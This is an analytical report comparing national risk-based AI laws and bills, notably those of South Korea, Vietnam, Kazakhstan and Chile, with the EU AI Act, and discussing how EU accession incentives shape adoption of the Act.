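1. It covers AI across the economy, not in one sector or only in government.
2. It bans some uses or practices outright.
3. It defines a class of high-risk systems, preferably with a list of uses.
4. Providers have duties before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use.
5. It names a regulator with responsibility for applying it.
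6. It sets penalties.

Canada's directive clearly has only the fourth and fifth. Its top two levels roughly amount to a high-risk class, but a questionnaire defines them, and they apply only to the federal government.

In the table, "partly" means the feature is weak, or the text leaves it to later rules or other authorities. "Unclear" means the published descriptions do not give enough information to tell whether the feature is present. The date is for the latest known step.

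| Country | Status | All sectors | Bans | High-risk class | Prior duties | Regulator | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kazakhstan | Law in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Peru | Law of 2023, regulation of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
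| Brazil | Bill; passed the Senate in December 2024, not law by July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Bill in the Senate; government filed a replacement on 4 December 2026 (features are those of the older text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | Government bill; favourable report for first debate in December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
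| Kenya | Bill of 2026, not law by July | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Nigeria | Bill of 2025, not law by July 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Turkey | Bill of June 2024 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | Drafts of 2022 and 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
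| Taiwan | Basic law of December 2025, risk framework of 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines of 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| ASEAN | Voluntary guide of 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, UK | Guidance, sector rules or a law without tiers | Varies | No | No | No | Varies | No |

The table leaves out Norway, which is incorporating the Act itself into national law, and the countries that align their laws with the EU's because they hope to join.

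Four countries outside that group have general AI rules in force that sort systems by risk. Most of the other entries in the table are bills. A bill that has not advanced since 2024 shows what influenced its sponsors that year, but gives little indication of what the country will do.

The laws in force differ most from the AI Act on prior duties. Unlike a list of bans, these duties require trained officials and technical standards.

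### Chile's bill, and the government's replacement for it

Chile's AI bill is one of the closest imitations of the EU's AI Act anywhere, and the Chilean government is now trying to replace it. The bill dates from 2023, and President Gabriel Boric's government added its own text in 2024. One of two Chilean experts Schwab and colleagues consulted described the Boric government's text as closely modelled on the AI Act, and recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

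CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) describes a Chilean bill with four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time remote biometric recognition in public places. AI in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter duties. A new authority would audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (a Chilean unit of account), or about 1.46 billion pesos (€1.3 million) at December 2026 values. The drafters took the tiers from the EU but set much lower penalties.

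Chile's President José Antonio Kast took office in March 2026. In August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the AI bill inherited from the previous government "incongruent" and criticised its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She looked instead to the United States and Singapore. Experts soon warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026).

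After waiting in vain for the government's new text, the Senate's committee on science and future challenges voted unanimously in early November for the general idea of the old bill and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The government filed its replacement on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes the replacement as an enabling framework law that concentrates on the state's role. The new text lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws.

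The replacement text's phrase "without prior authorisation" is close to the EU's approach, since the AI Act does not require a public authority's permission for most high-risk systems either. The provider of a CV-screening tool, for example, checks its own product and signs a declaration. The change to penalties is more important. If the Senate accepts the replacement, someone treated unfairly by an AI hiring tool in Chile will have to rely on labour, consumer or data protection law, and the AI law will add no fine of its own.

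The EU-style text and the government's text are now before the same chamber. A tracker that lists Chile under "EU-style bill pending" is still correct, but only just. The senators' unanimous vote was only for legislating in general, so it does not show that they prefer the EU-style text to the government's.

### Colombia

In July 2025 Colombia's science ministry (MinCiencias) introduced a bill with a similar structure. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Bill in Colombia* (2026) describes four risk levels and duties for everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle, from developers to users. El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas* lists the levels as prohibited, high, medium and low. The ministry would lead a new National AI Authority, which would classify risks, issue technical guidelines and run regulatory sandboxes (MinCiencias, 2025). Other bodies, including the consumer and competition regulator,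 would share the work.

Four risk levels with a ban at the top strongly suggest borrowing from the AI Act, but structure alone is weaker evidence than Turkey's fines or the Chilean Senate's statement. Letting a science ministry decide which uses are dangerous is a local choice, and it would make the same institution responsible for promoting AI research.

The bill got as far as a favourable report for its first debate, dated 4 December 2025 (Congreso de Colombia, *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate*, 2025). Colombia then elected a new Congress, which began work on 20 July 2026. Under Colombian procedure, an ordinary bill carries over to the next session only if it has passed its first debate, so the favourable report alone was not enough to save it. Universidad Externado's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.16* (2026) tracks AI proposals filed in the new Congress, which would compete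 with the 2025 bill if it survived.

### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya and Nigeria have proposed some of the most demanding duties for providers that Schwab and colleagues found anywhere, but neither country had enacted them by the end of July 2026. Kenya's AI bill of 2026 and Nigeria's digital economy bill of 2025 would both require providers to assess risks. Both would also let a regulator vet and accredit the auditors who check companies' AI systems.

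The idea of requiring outside audits may not come from the EU. Schwab and colleagues trace it to financial and standards regulation, where such audits are routine. The AI Act uses outside bodies mainly for regulated products and some biometrics, so if the African audits covered hiring or credit scoring, these laws would have stricter audit rules than the EU's. They would also require enough competent auditors. Nigeria's bill would have the minister publish an annual report on compliance and on AI's effects in each sector, which would at least show whether those auditors are available.

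Kenya already has guidance or strategy documents on many of the same subjects, while Nigeria has only proposals, so a failed bill would leave Nigeria with less than Kenya.

### Turkey and the softer Asian approaches

The Turkish bill of 2024 contained little detail apart from its fines. It referred to high-risk systems without giving a list like the EU's Annex III, and did not say which authority would supervise them. The bill almost certainly borrowed from the EU but would have created only a small part of the EU's system, which shows why similarity in wording and similarity in substance need separate tests.

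Thailand has moved from close imitation of the EU to a looser design, or, in policy transfer terms, from copying towards emulation. A 2022 draft decree separated prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk AI, much as the European Commission's proposal had done. Draft principles that Thailand's electronic transactions agency released for comment in 2025 would instead let sector regulators decide which uses to ban or treat as high-risk. Nobody can say how strict the rules would be until the regulators have listed those uses.

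Taiwan's legislature passed a basic law on AI in December 2025. It sets out principles and assigns tasks to the government, but includes no fines for companies. Schwab and colleagues report that under the risk framework that followed in 2026, sectoral authorities must classify AI risks in fifteen domains. The EU's AI Act itself imposes duties on companies whose products are on its high-risk list, whereas in Taiwan any duties for companies would have to come from the laws of each sector.

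Malaysia published voluntary AI guidelines in 2024, and its digital minister announced plans for an AI law in 2025. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also issued a voluntary guide in 2024, with no penalties for companies that ignore it. The guide advises companies to choose the level of human involvement based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. A person might make each decision, supervise and step in when needed, or leave the system to run. This approach is risk-based, but it follows a framework that Singapore first published in 2019.

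### What a count of provisions adds

Schwab and colleagues' survey of general-purpose AI rules in 20 jurisdictions is the most systematic recent comparison, though it covers something narrower than risk-tiered laws. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules in four areas, ranging from risk assessment to incident reporting. They recorded an area as empty only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

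The search found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, but only 22% of their provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas. Japan and Kenya also covered all four, but without any binding law. The gap between total and binding provisions was widest in evaluation, where six of the 136 provisions on testing or checking AI were binding.

These figures are only indirect evidence about risk tiers, because the study counts only rules that address general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. It would count a voluntary guide to testing chatbots but not a strict law on hiring software that never mentioned such models. A country could therefore copy all of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and still score poorly. The sample also leaves out Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Colombia, Turkey, Thailand and Malaysia. The researchers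 acknowledge that the EU's full coverage partly reflects their method, since they built their categories partly from the AI Act.

The paper reports that, outside the EU and South Korea, every text in its sample that makes risk assessment mandatory is attached to a bill, and it names those of Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria. It also finds that other countries have adopted the Act's high-risk class for systems, but none has adopted its separate class of general-purpose AI models by name. This fits the fact that uses such as recruitment exist in every country, while few countries have a company that trains large models.

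The paper contradicts itself in places. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation says that Article 30 of South Korea's law does. For Taiwan, the summary table shows some coverage of evaluation, while the text reports none. These errors don't change the broad pattern, but the individual entries need checking against the laws.

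### Were there really so few copies?

In 2025 CEPA found few imitators of the AI Act. It listed Peru, which also had seventeen AI bills, and drafts in Canada and Brazil. The list wrongly included Canada's bill, which had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, though Coringrato was still discussing its prospects that July. It also omitted Chile's bill, which was then before Congress.

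CEPA deliberately left South Korea out of its count of countries that had copied the EU's AI Act. It discussed South Korea's law, which parliament had passed in December 2024, but did not consider it a real copy because it lacked the EU's bans, heavy checks before launch and large fines. That judgement is defensible, but the total depends on the definition, and South Korea would count if a copy needed only a high-risk class with duties attached.

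Kazakhstan and Vietnam then passed their laws in November and December 2025, and Colombia, Kenya and Nigeria produced bills. More than a few governments have now drafted or enacted risk-based AI laws, so CEPA's "few" is out of date. Its forecast has held up better for the countries it expected to go their own way. Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK still have no law with EU-style tiers. The new laws have come from other Asian countries. All three of CEPA's examples were in the Americas, where Canada's bill has failed, Brazil's had not become law by July 2026, and Chile's government wants to replace its own.

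## What did South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan keep and change?

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). South Korea's followed on 22 January and Vietnam's on 1 March. Each covers the whole economy, sorts AI systems by risk and puts a ministry in charge. All three resemble the EU's law but took effect before its high-risk duties, which do not start until December 2027.

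The three laws differ from the EU's AI Act, and from each other, in how a system gets into the top tier, which practices they ban, and who checks a product before people use it. They also differ in whom the duties protect, which in South Korea changes the law's purpose.

### Getting into the top tier

The top tier of South Korea's AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, is "high-impact AI". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives a two-part definition. The system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be used in one of ten listed areas or in another added by presidential decree. The list includes hiring, lending, school assessment, medical devices, nuclear plants and transport. The EU divides such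 uses and products between two annexes, one for sensitive uses and one for products covered by its older safety laws. South Korea merged the two and refers to its own statutes, such as its Medical Devices Act, instead of EU laws it does not have.

The Ministry of Science and ICT then narrowed the tier through guidelines. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reports that the guidelines include hiring tools only if the hiring is fully automated, and loan reviews only if they are of certain kinds and AI significantly affects them. The ministry has said that few current systems other than highly autonomous cars qualify. A CV-screening tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter is high-risk in the EU but probably falls outside the Korean tier.

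Vietnam sorts AI systems into three risk levels. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government news service's English translation, defines high-risk systems as those capable of significant harm to life, health, people's rights and interests, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems are those that may confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, which is close to the EU tier with transparency duties. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems by their effect on rights and safety, their sector and the number of people they reach. Providers must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before a medium- or high-risk system goes into use. The Prime Minister also issues a list of high-risk systems, so the executive can change which systems count as high-risk without going back to parliament.

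Kazakhstan also has three levels, but the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bases them on what would happen if a system failed or stopped. A failure of a medium-risk system could make its users less efficient or cause them moral or material harm. A failure of a high-risk system could cause an emergency or significantly damage defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. The system's owner or holder assigns the level under the country's rules for classifying information technology.

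Read literally, the Kazakh definition covers only the harm from a breakdown, which leaves out most of what the EU worries about in hiring or lending. A credit-scoring tool could run for ten years without a fault and still turn down every applicant from one region. The EU's high-risk tier includes such a tool because of its purpose.

### The bans

South Korea's law has no prohibited tier. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) notes that the law does not explicitly ban any use of AI, although Korean civic groups had campaigned for EU-style prohibitions. A company could therefore sell software that infers employees' emotions at work, which the EU bans, unless another Korean law prohibited it.

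Only two of the acts Vietnam prohibits closely resemble those on the EU's list: using deception to manipulate people in ways that seriously harm them, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people. The others include using AI to break any other law, training on unlawfully obtained data, disabling human oversight, and spreading false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Vietnam's list does not specifically ban social scoring, scraping faces from the internet, or live facial recognition by police.

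Kazakhstan kept more of the EU's list of banned practices than South Korea or Vietnam did. It bans seven capabilities, including manipulation, social scoring, biometric sorting of people for discriminatory purposes, and reading emotions without consent. The social scoring clause covers assessments of people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour", a phrase also found in Article 5 of the EU's Act. This wording comes from an unofficial translation, and the translator may have drawn on the EU's English version, but the structure of the clause matches too.

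The two laws differ after that phrase, because the EU bans such scores only where they lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Kazakhstan dropped this condition and added an exception for cases that other laws provide for. Dropping the condition makes its ban wider on paper than the EU's, and the ban might even cover ordinary credit scoring. But the exception lets parliament narrow the ban with any later statute.

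### Duties before and after launch

Vietnam kept the EU's sequence for high-risk systems almost unchanged. The provider must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, keep a technical file and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and step in. The system must then pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service. For most high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire a registered body, but an outside body must assess systems on a separate certification list. The EU has a similar split, though in Vietnam the Prime Minister decides which systems go on the list.

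After launch, Vietnamese providers and deployers must report serious incidents, and officials periodically inspect high-risk systems. Officials can order a provider to reclassify a system or suspend its use. Providers must explain a system's purpose, main inputs and risk controls to the authorities, but they do not have to disclose source code or detailed algorithms.

South Korea's list is shorter. A company that offers high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight, and documents that prove all this. Unlike the EU's Act, the statute has no separate requirements for logging, accuracy or cybersecurity, although the ministry's guidelines address some matters the statute omits, such as data management and testing. A government decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear plants and self-driving cars and ships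 from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors.

South Korea does not require AI systems to be certified before launch. Companies review whether their own products are high-impact and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. They "shall endeavor" to assess a product's effect on fundamental rights, according to the wording quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. They have an incentive to do so because public agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed. Outside testing also seems to be voluntary. Schwab and colleagues' survey is inconsistent on whether Article 30 obliges developers to evaluate their models, but the article's heading in Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", suggests that it does not.

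Kazakhstan has risk tiers, but little in its statute depends on them. Every owner of an AI system must manage its risks, whatever its tier. The steps are close to those in Article 9 of the EU's Act, including identifying known and foreseeable risks, considering misuse and choosing "appropriate and targeted" measures, and owners must update this work at least once a year. A system's tier mainly affects how much documentation it needs and, for some infrastructure and state databases, which security rules apply. An audit is compulsory only for owners who want their high-risk system on a voluntary official list of trusted systems.

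The regulator in each country also promotes AI. South Korea's science ministry writes the national AI plan and investigates breaches. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads, and other ministries and provincial governments are responsible for their own areas. Kazakhstan's law gives supervision to an "authorised body" in the central government. That body also lists the sectors where the state wants AI introduced first.

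### Whom the Korean duties protect

The EU's Act sets separate duties for the provider of a system and the deployer that uses it. The Korean statute regulates one category, the "AI business operator", which includes companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using it. Before the government's decree came out, the Future of Privacy Forum interpreted these two groups as roughly matching the EU's split between developers and deployers.

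The ministry decided otherwise because it was worried about burdening every industry that uses AI. Its guidelines treat a company that merely uses an AI product in its own work as a "user". The law protects users and gives them no duties as business operators.

Park illustrates the result with an example in which a developer makes a recruitment tool, a startup resells it, and a company uses it to choose among job applicants. In the EU, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect applicants. Under the ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller have duties that protect the hiring company. The only provision that clearly concerns applicants is the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which is voluntary.

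Park, a law professor in Seoul, is not neutral, since he advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and now sits on the presidential AI council that wants the law amended. But this part of his case depends on the wording of published guidelines, which is hard to read any other way. He also notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts, which might well decide that companies using AI were meant to have duties, since the legislators modelled the law on the EU's. The guidelines are also inconsistent, because in places they recommend considering the people affected.

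Vietnam avoided this problem by keeping the EU's distinctions between roles. Its law defines developers, providers, deployers, users and "affected persons" separately, and gives affected persons a right to general information about high-risk systems. Kazakhstan gives rights to explanations only to "users", whom it defines as people using a system for some task. A borrower whose details are entered by a bank clerk probably does not qualify, though one who fills in a form in the bank's app might.

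### South Korea's rule for very large models

South Korea is the only one of the three with separate duties for the largest models. They apply to systems that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and are risky enough to have broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* set deadlines of three months for the first report, one month after a material change and seven days after a serious incident.

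The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. Park traces the Korean rule partly to a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed and partly to declarations from the international AI safety summits. In early 2026 no Korean model reached the Korean threshold. Park cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, so the rule at first applied to a few American companies at most. He also doubts that training computation is still the right measure, since models now gain much of their ability from computation done while they answer.

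### Foreign companies

South Korea's law covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be broader than the EU's reach, because a company might fall under it without putting a system on the Korean market. However, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), foreign AI businesses with no office in South Korea need a representative there only if they pass any one of several thresholds. These include total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) and AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million). Park lists two more: an average of at least a million users in Korea over the last quarter of the previous year, and an earlier fine under the law.

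Vietnam requires any foreign provider of a high-risk system, whatever its size, to have a legal contact point in the country. If the system requires outside certification, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A small foreign software company might therefore face more requirements in Vietnam than in South Korea. The Kazakh law has no clause on foreign providers. Its bans apply to creating and operating systems "on the territory" of Kazakhstan, so it is unclear whether they cover systems that run on servers elsewhere.

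### One credit-scoring tool under four laws

The table shows how the four laws would apply to a tool that a software company sells to banks for scoring loan applicants. Neither the Vietnamese nor the Kazakh statute mentions credit scoring, so the tiers in those columns reflect the most natural reading of the general definitions.

| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
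| Tier | High-risk; on the Annex III list | High-impact, if AI significantly affects the loan decision | Probably high-risk; the Prime Minister's list can settle it | Probably medium-risk; the owner or holder decides |
| Before launch | Vendor: risk management, data checks, technical file, logging, oversight design, declaration, registration. Bank: assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Vendor: check of the tier, plans for risk, explanation and user protection, human oversight, records. Rights assessment voluntary | Vendor: classification, notice to the ministry, risk management, data checks, technical file, logs, oversight design, conformity assessment | Owner or holder: risk management, security, documentation, check that no ban applies |
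| Who checks it | Vendor | Vendor; the ministry confirms the tier on request | Vendor, or an outside body if the tool is on the certification list | Owner or holder; outside audit only for the trusted list |
| What a refused applicant can get | An explanation from the bank | Very little, on the ministry's interpretation | General information; compensation from the bank for proven damage | An explanation, if the applicant counts as a "user" |
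| Start | December 2027 | January 2026 | March 2026; September 2027 for tools already in use | January 2026 |

In all four places, the vendor can probably launch the tool based on its own statement that it complies. The laws differ more in how they treat the applicant. Under Vietnam's unusual compensation rule, the deployer of a high-risk system that causes damage has to pay even if everyone followed the law, and can then try to recover the money from the provider. The applicant would still have to show that the refusal caused a loss, which is not easy when the loan was never made.

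In Kazakhstan, a bank's credit-scoring tool sits in the middle risk tier and needs no outside check. It may still fall under the ban on social scoring, because it rates people by their past behaviour and predicted characteristics. The ban has an exception for scoring provided for by law, and a careful bank would look for a banking or credit-history law that covers its tool before relying on that exception.

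### Copying, emulation or combination?

South Korea is a case of emulation. Its law follows the EU's idea of one law for all sectors, with a list of sensitive uses and duties for the companies behind them, but most of the details are not the EU's. The government described its approach as "balancing facilitation and regulation" while the bill was in parliament and as "pro-innovation" afterwards. The law's contents fit these descriptions, with seventeen articles on developing technology and industry and six on what companies must do. The ministry names three sources for its guidelines on company duties: a guide from Korea's telecommunications standards body, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the EU's Act.

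The regulatory half of the Korean law is hard to imagine in its present form without the EU's Act. The term "high-impact" came from Canada's failed bill, and the rule on very large models was partly influenced by California. One could therefore call this combination instead, but these borrowings amount to a label and a single article.

Vietnam is a better example of combination. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the state news agency, names the EU and South Korea as models for the law's safeguards and compares its measures to promote AI with Japan's. The law's text supports this. It defines AI as the electronic execution of human abilities and lists the same five as the Korean law, in the same order: learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and the understanding of language. Its definition of an AI system follows the EU's instead. Rajah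 & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes much of the law as lifted from the EU's, which is fair for the chapter on high-risk systems but not for the bans or the long chapters on infrastructure and industry.

Kazakhstan's law is the hardest of the three to classify. It names no foreign model, and its stated goals are to develop AI and spread its use. Its bans and risk-management steps follow the EU's wording more literally than the other two laws do, but its tiers come from elsewhere, most likely from Kazakhstan's existing rules on information systems. The law is best described as copying passages from the EU but not its system, and it is probably the least like the EU's of the three.

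### Product safety without the rest of EU law

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the EU's AI Act to become a global template and thought this would partly defeat its purpose. Their argument starts from the fact that the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis by itself. So the legislators used their power over the single market and wrote the Act as a product safety law.

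The Act follows product safety law, which multiplies a harm's probability by its severity. This works well for a lift cable but less well for discrimination, loss of dignity, or many small intrusions that only become serious when they add up. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so providers and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice. Countries that copy the Act copy these weaknesses, and as more countries do so, it becomes harder to agree on something better in a treaty.

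The South Korean and Kazakh parliaments have no such limit on their powers, so they could write laws that give people rights against those who use AI on them. If either parliament copies the EU's design, it adopts a workaround for a constitutional problem it does not have.

In the EU, the AI Act is one of several legal protections. Someone refused a loan can also turn to data protection law, anti-discrimination law and national courts, and through those courts to the EU's Court of Justice. A country that borrows the Act's model gets only the product safety rules and has to supply the other protections itself.

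South Korea has active courts and regulators. Its Supreme Court overturned a regulator's sanctions against Facebook in 2023, and its privacy authority suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. The problem with the Korean AI law is its wording. The drafters wrote "user" where the EU's Act protects anyone affected, and the ministry interpreted the word to include banks and employers. This is a worse outcome than Almada and Radu predicted, because the Korean law loses even the limited protection that a product safety law gives to bystanders.

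Vietnam is closer to that case. It adopted the EU's conformity assessments, technical files and provider duties, but it is a one-party state, and someone harmed by a government AI system cannot count on a court independent of the government. The right to compensation from deployers may be useful against a private bank, but it is less useful against a ministry.

The changes to the EU's bans also support their argument. The bans are the part of the Act that least resembles product safety law, since no amount of testing or paperwork makes a prohibited practice legal. South Korea dropped them, Vietnam replaced most of them and Kazakhstan qualified some of the most important ones. The three countries kept much more of the Act's procedures for making a product than of its limits on what anyone may do with it.

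### The state's own systems

Governments are among the most likely users of AI that can ruin someone's life, for instance by stopping a benefit or identifying the wrong suspect. The EU's Act covers many such uses but excludes military, defence and national security systems, so countries that modelled their laws on it started from a text that already exempted these systems.

South Korea exempts systems used only for defence or security. Its high-impact list includes decisions by public bodies and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations, but the guidelines limit the public-services category mainly to certain fully automated decisions. On the ministry's interpretation, a welfare office that buys a system to detect fraud would count as a user, and the law would protect the office rather than the people it investigates. The example is realistic, since a report on AI in Korean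 welfare published by APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, raises concerns about privacy and consent in such systems. A separate law on AI in public administration should fill part of the gap. From 28 February 2027, it will require public bodies to assess the impact of the AI they use.

Vietnam's law has the strongest written rules on government use of AI. It exempts systems used solely for defence, security and cryptography. Elsewhere in government, an official who relies on an AI system remains responsible for the decision. In VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, stressed the principle behind this rule, that AI is a support tool and people keep the final responsibility in critical matters. An agency that runs a high-risk system must also write and publish an impact report, except for state secrets,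 business secrets and personal data. But the agency is reporting on itself, and the state decides what is secret.

The Kazakh law does not require such a report. Its bans apply to the state as well as to companies, but the exceptions for social scoring and emotion recognition let a government with a parliamentary majority authorise its own use of either.

### Is a thin template better than nothing?

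One reply to Almada and Radu is that even a thin law sets minimum requirements. Judges, journalists and later, more ambitious regulators can use a technical file, a log and the name of a provider, even if the law that required them was about product safety. Vietnamese agencies must now publish some information about their high-risk systems. A Kazakh company that sells manipulative software is breaking the law, regardless of what the state allows itself to do.

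There is some evidence that the EU's example made South Korea's AI law stricter. The ministry had wanted a clause that would allow AI first and regulate it later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, the first bill lapsed in 2024, and the law that parliament passed that December did not include the clause. Officials have hinted to Park that they included regulation at all because they needed the support of these groups and of progressive lawmakers. Without the EU as a reference point, the Korean law would probably have looked more like Japan's, which promotes AI and imposes few duties.

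The reply is persuasive up to a point, but minimum protections help only those they cover, and in South Korea these are at present mostly the companies that buy AI. An amendment could fix this. The presidential council has told the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" as the protected party, and by early 2026 the ministry had set up a task force to draft the change.

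## How does the prospect of EU membership change the choice?

A country that wants to join the EU must eventually adopt the AI Act, because members have to take over the acquis, the whole body of EU law, and the Act is now part of it. Its government still decides when to adopt the Act's rules, in what order and in what legal form. By contrast, Chile's government can try to replace an EU-style bill, and South Korea's parliament could leave out the bans.

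The AI Act's legal form complicates preparation for membership. Negotiators designed the accession process when most of the law that candidates had to adopt consisted of directives, which each country writes into its own statutes. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in member states and will apply in a candidate country from the day it joins, whether or not the national parliament has copied it. *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026) points out that candidates must prepare for a law that cannot apply to them yet, and that the EU has given them no official guidance on how to do it.

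A candidate country can pass a stand-by act, which names the future authorities and procedures but takes effect only on accession, or it can put selected duties into national law now, as temporary rules that the EU regulation later replaces. Krivokapić and Muftić recommend stand-by acts to countries close to joining. A stand-by act would leave a country that may wait another ten years without rules in the meantime, so they suggest that such a country adopt the parts of the regulation that are useful at home. Either way, a candidate should leave out tasks that belong to the Commission. For example, if Albania set up an agency to supervise general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Office would take over that role on accession.

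Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not candidates in this sense, but they have even less say over the content of the rules. The European Economic Area (EEA) gives their companies access to the EU's single market. In return, the three countries adopt single-market law but have no vote when the EU passes or amends it.

### When is a reform worth its cost?

The best-known explanation of why candidates adopt EU rules is the external incentives model, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier developed for the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 and restate in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017). In this model, accession is a bargain in which the EU offers a reward and withholds it from governments that do not meet its conditions. A government complies if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses at home by adopting the rules.

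A government's expected gain from complying depends on how large the reward is, how soon it will arrive and how credible the EU is. The government has to believe both that the EU will admit it if it complies and that the EU will refuse it if it does not. It weighs the gain against lost votes and coalition partners, resistance from groups that can block a reform, and the money and staff needed to carry it out. Governments also need to know exactly what the EU wants, because they tend to delay or do the wrong thing when the conditions are vague.

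The model is verbal, but its core fits on one line. A government adopts the rules when

(p − q) × R > C

where R is the value of membership to the government, p is the chance of admission if it adopts the rules, q is the chance if it doesn't, and C is the domestic cost. Suppose membership is worth 100 points and the remaining reforms would cost 30. A government that discounts the future by 7% a year values a reward ten years away at about half of its present value.

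| What the government believes | p | q | Expected gain | Decision at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU will keep its promise | 80% | 0% | 80 | Adopt |
| The promise has faded | 25% | 0% | 25 | Don't adopt |
| The EU may admit it anyway | 80% | 60% | 20 | Don't adopt |
| The EU will keep its promise, in ten years | 80% | 0% | 41 | Adopt |
| The EU may keep its promise, in ten years | 50% | 0% | 25 | Don't adopt |

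When the promise of membership becomes less credible, this government stops reforming, even though membership is worth as much as before and the reforms are no more burdensome. It would resume once it put its chances of joining above 30%. It would also stop if the EU seemed too eager to enlarge, because it would then gain little by complying.

Turkey and North Macedonia are Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's main examples of countries where the promise of membership lost credibility. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55–59% of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership, most of them regardless of whether Turkey met the conditions. Vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, froze about half of Turkey's negotiating chapters. Greece blocked North Macedonia from starting talks because of a dispute over the country's name. Both countries had made democratic progress but went backwards once it was clear that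 the EU would not reward them soon. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence because there are only two cases and both countries had other problems that may have contributed.

An AI law fits the model slightly awkwardly because it is one of thousands of requirements, and passing it alone hardly changes a country's chance of admission. If the law's drawbacks amount to one point and it raises that chance by half a percentage point, the gain is only half a point and the government will postpone it. But if the Commission makes the law a condition for finishing the talks, membership depends on it, and one point is very small compared with the value of joining.

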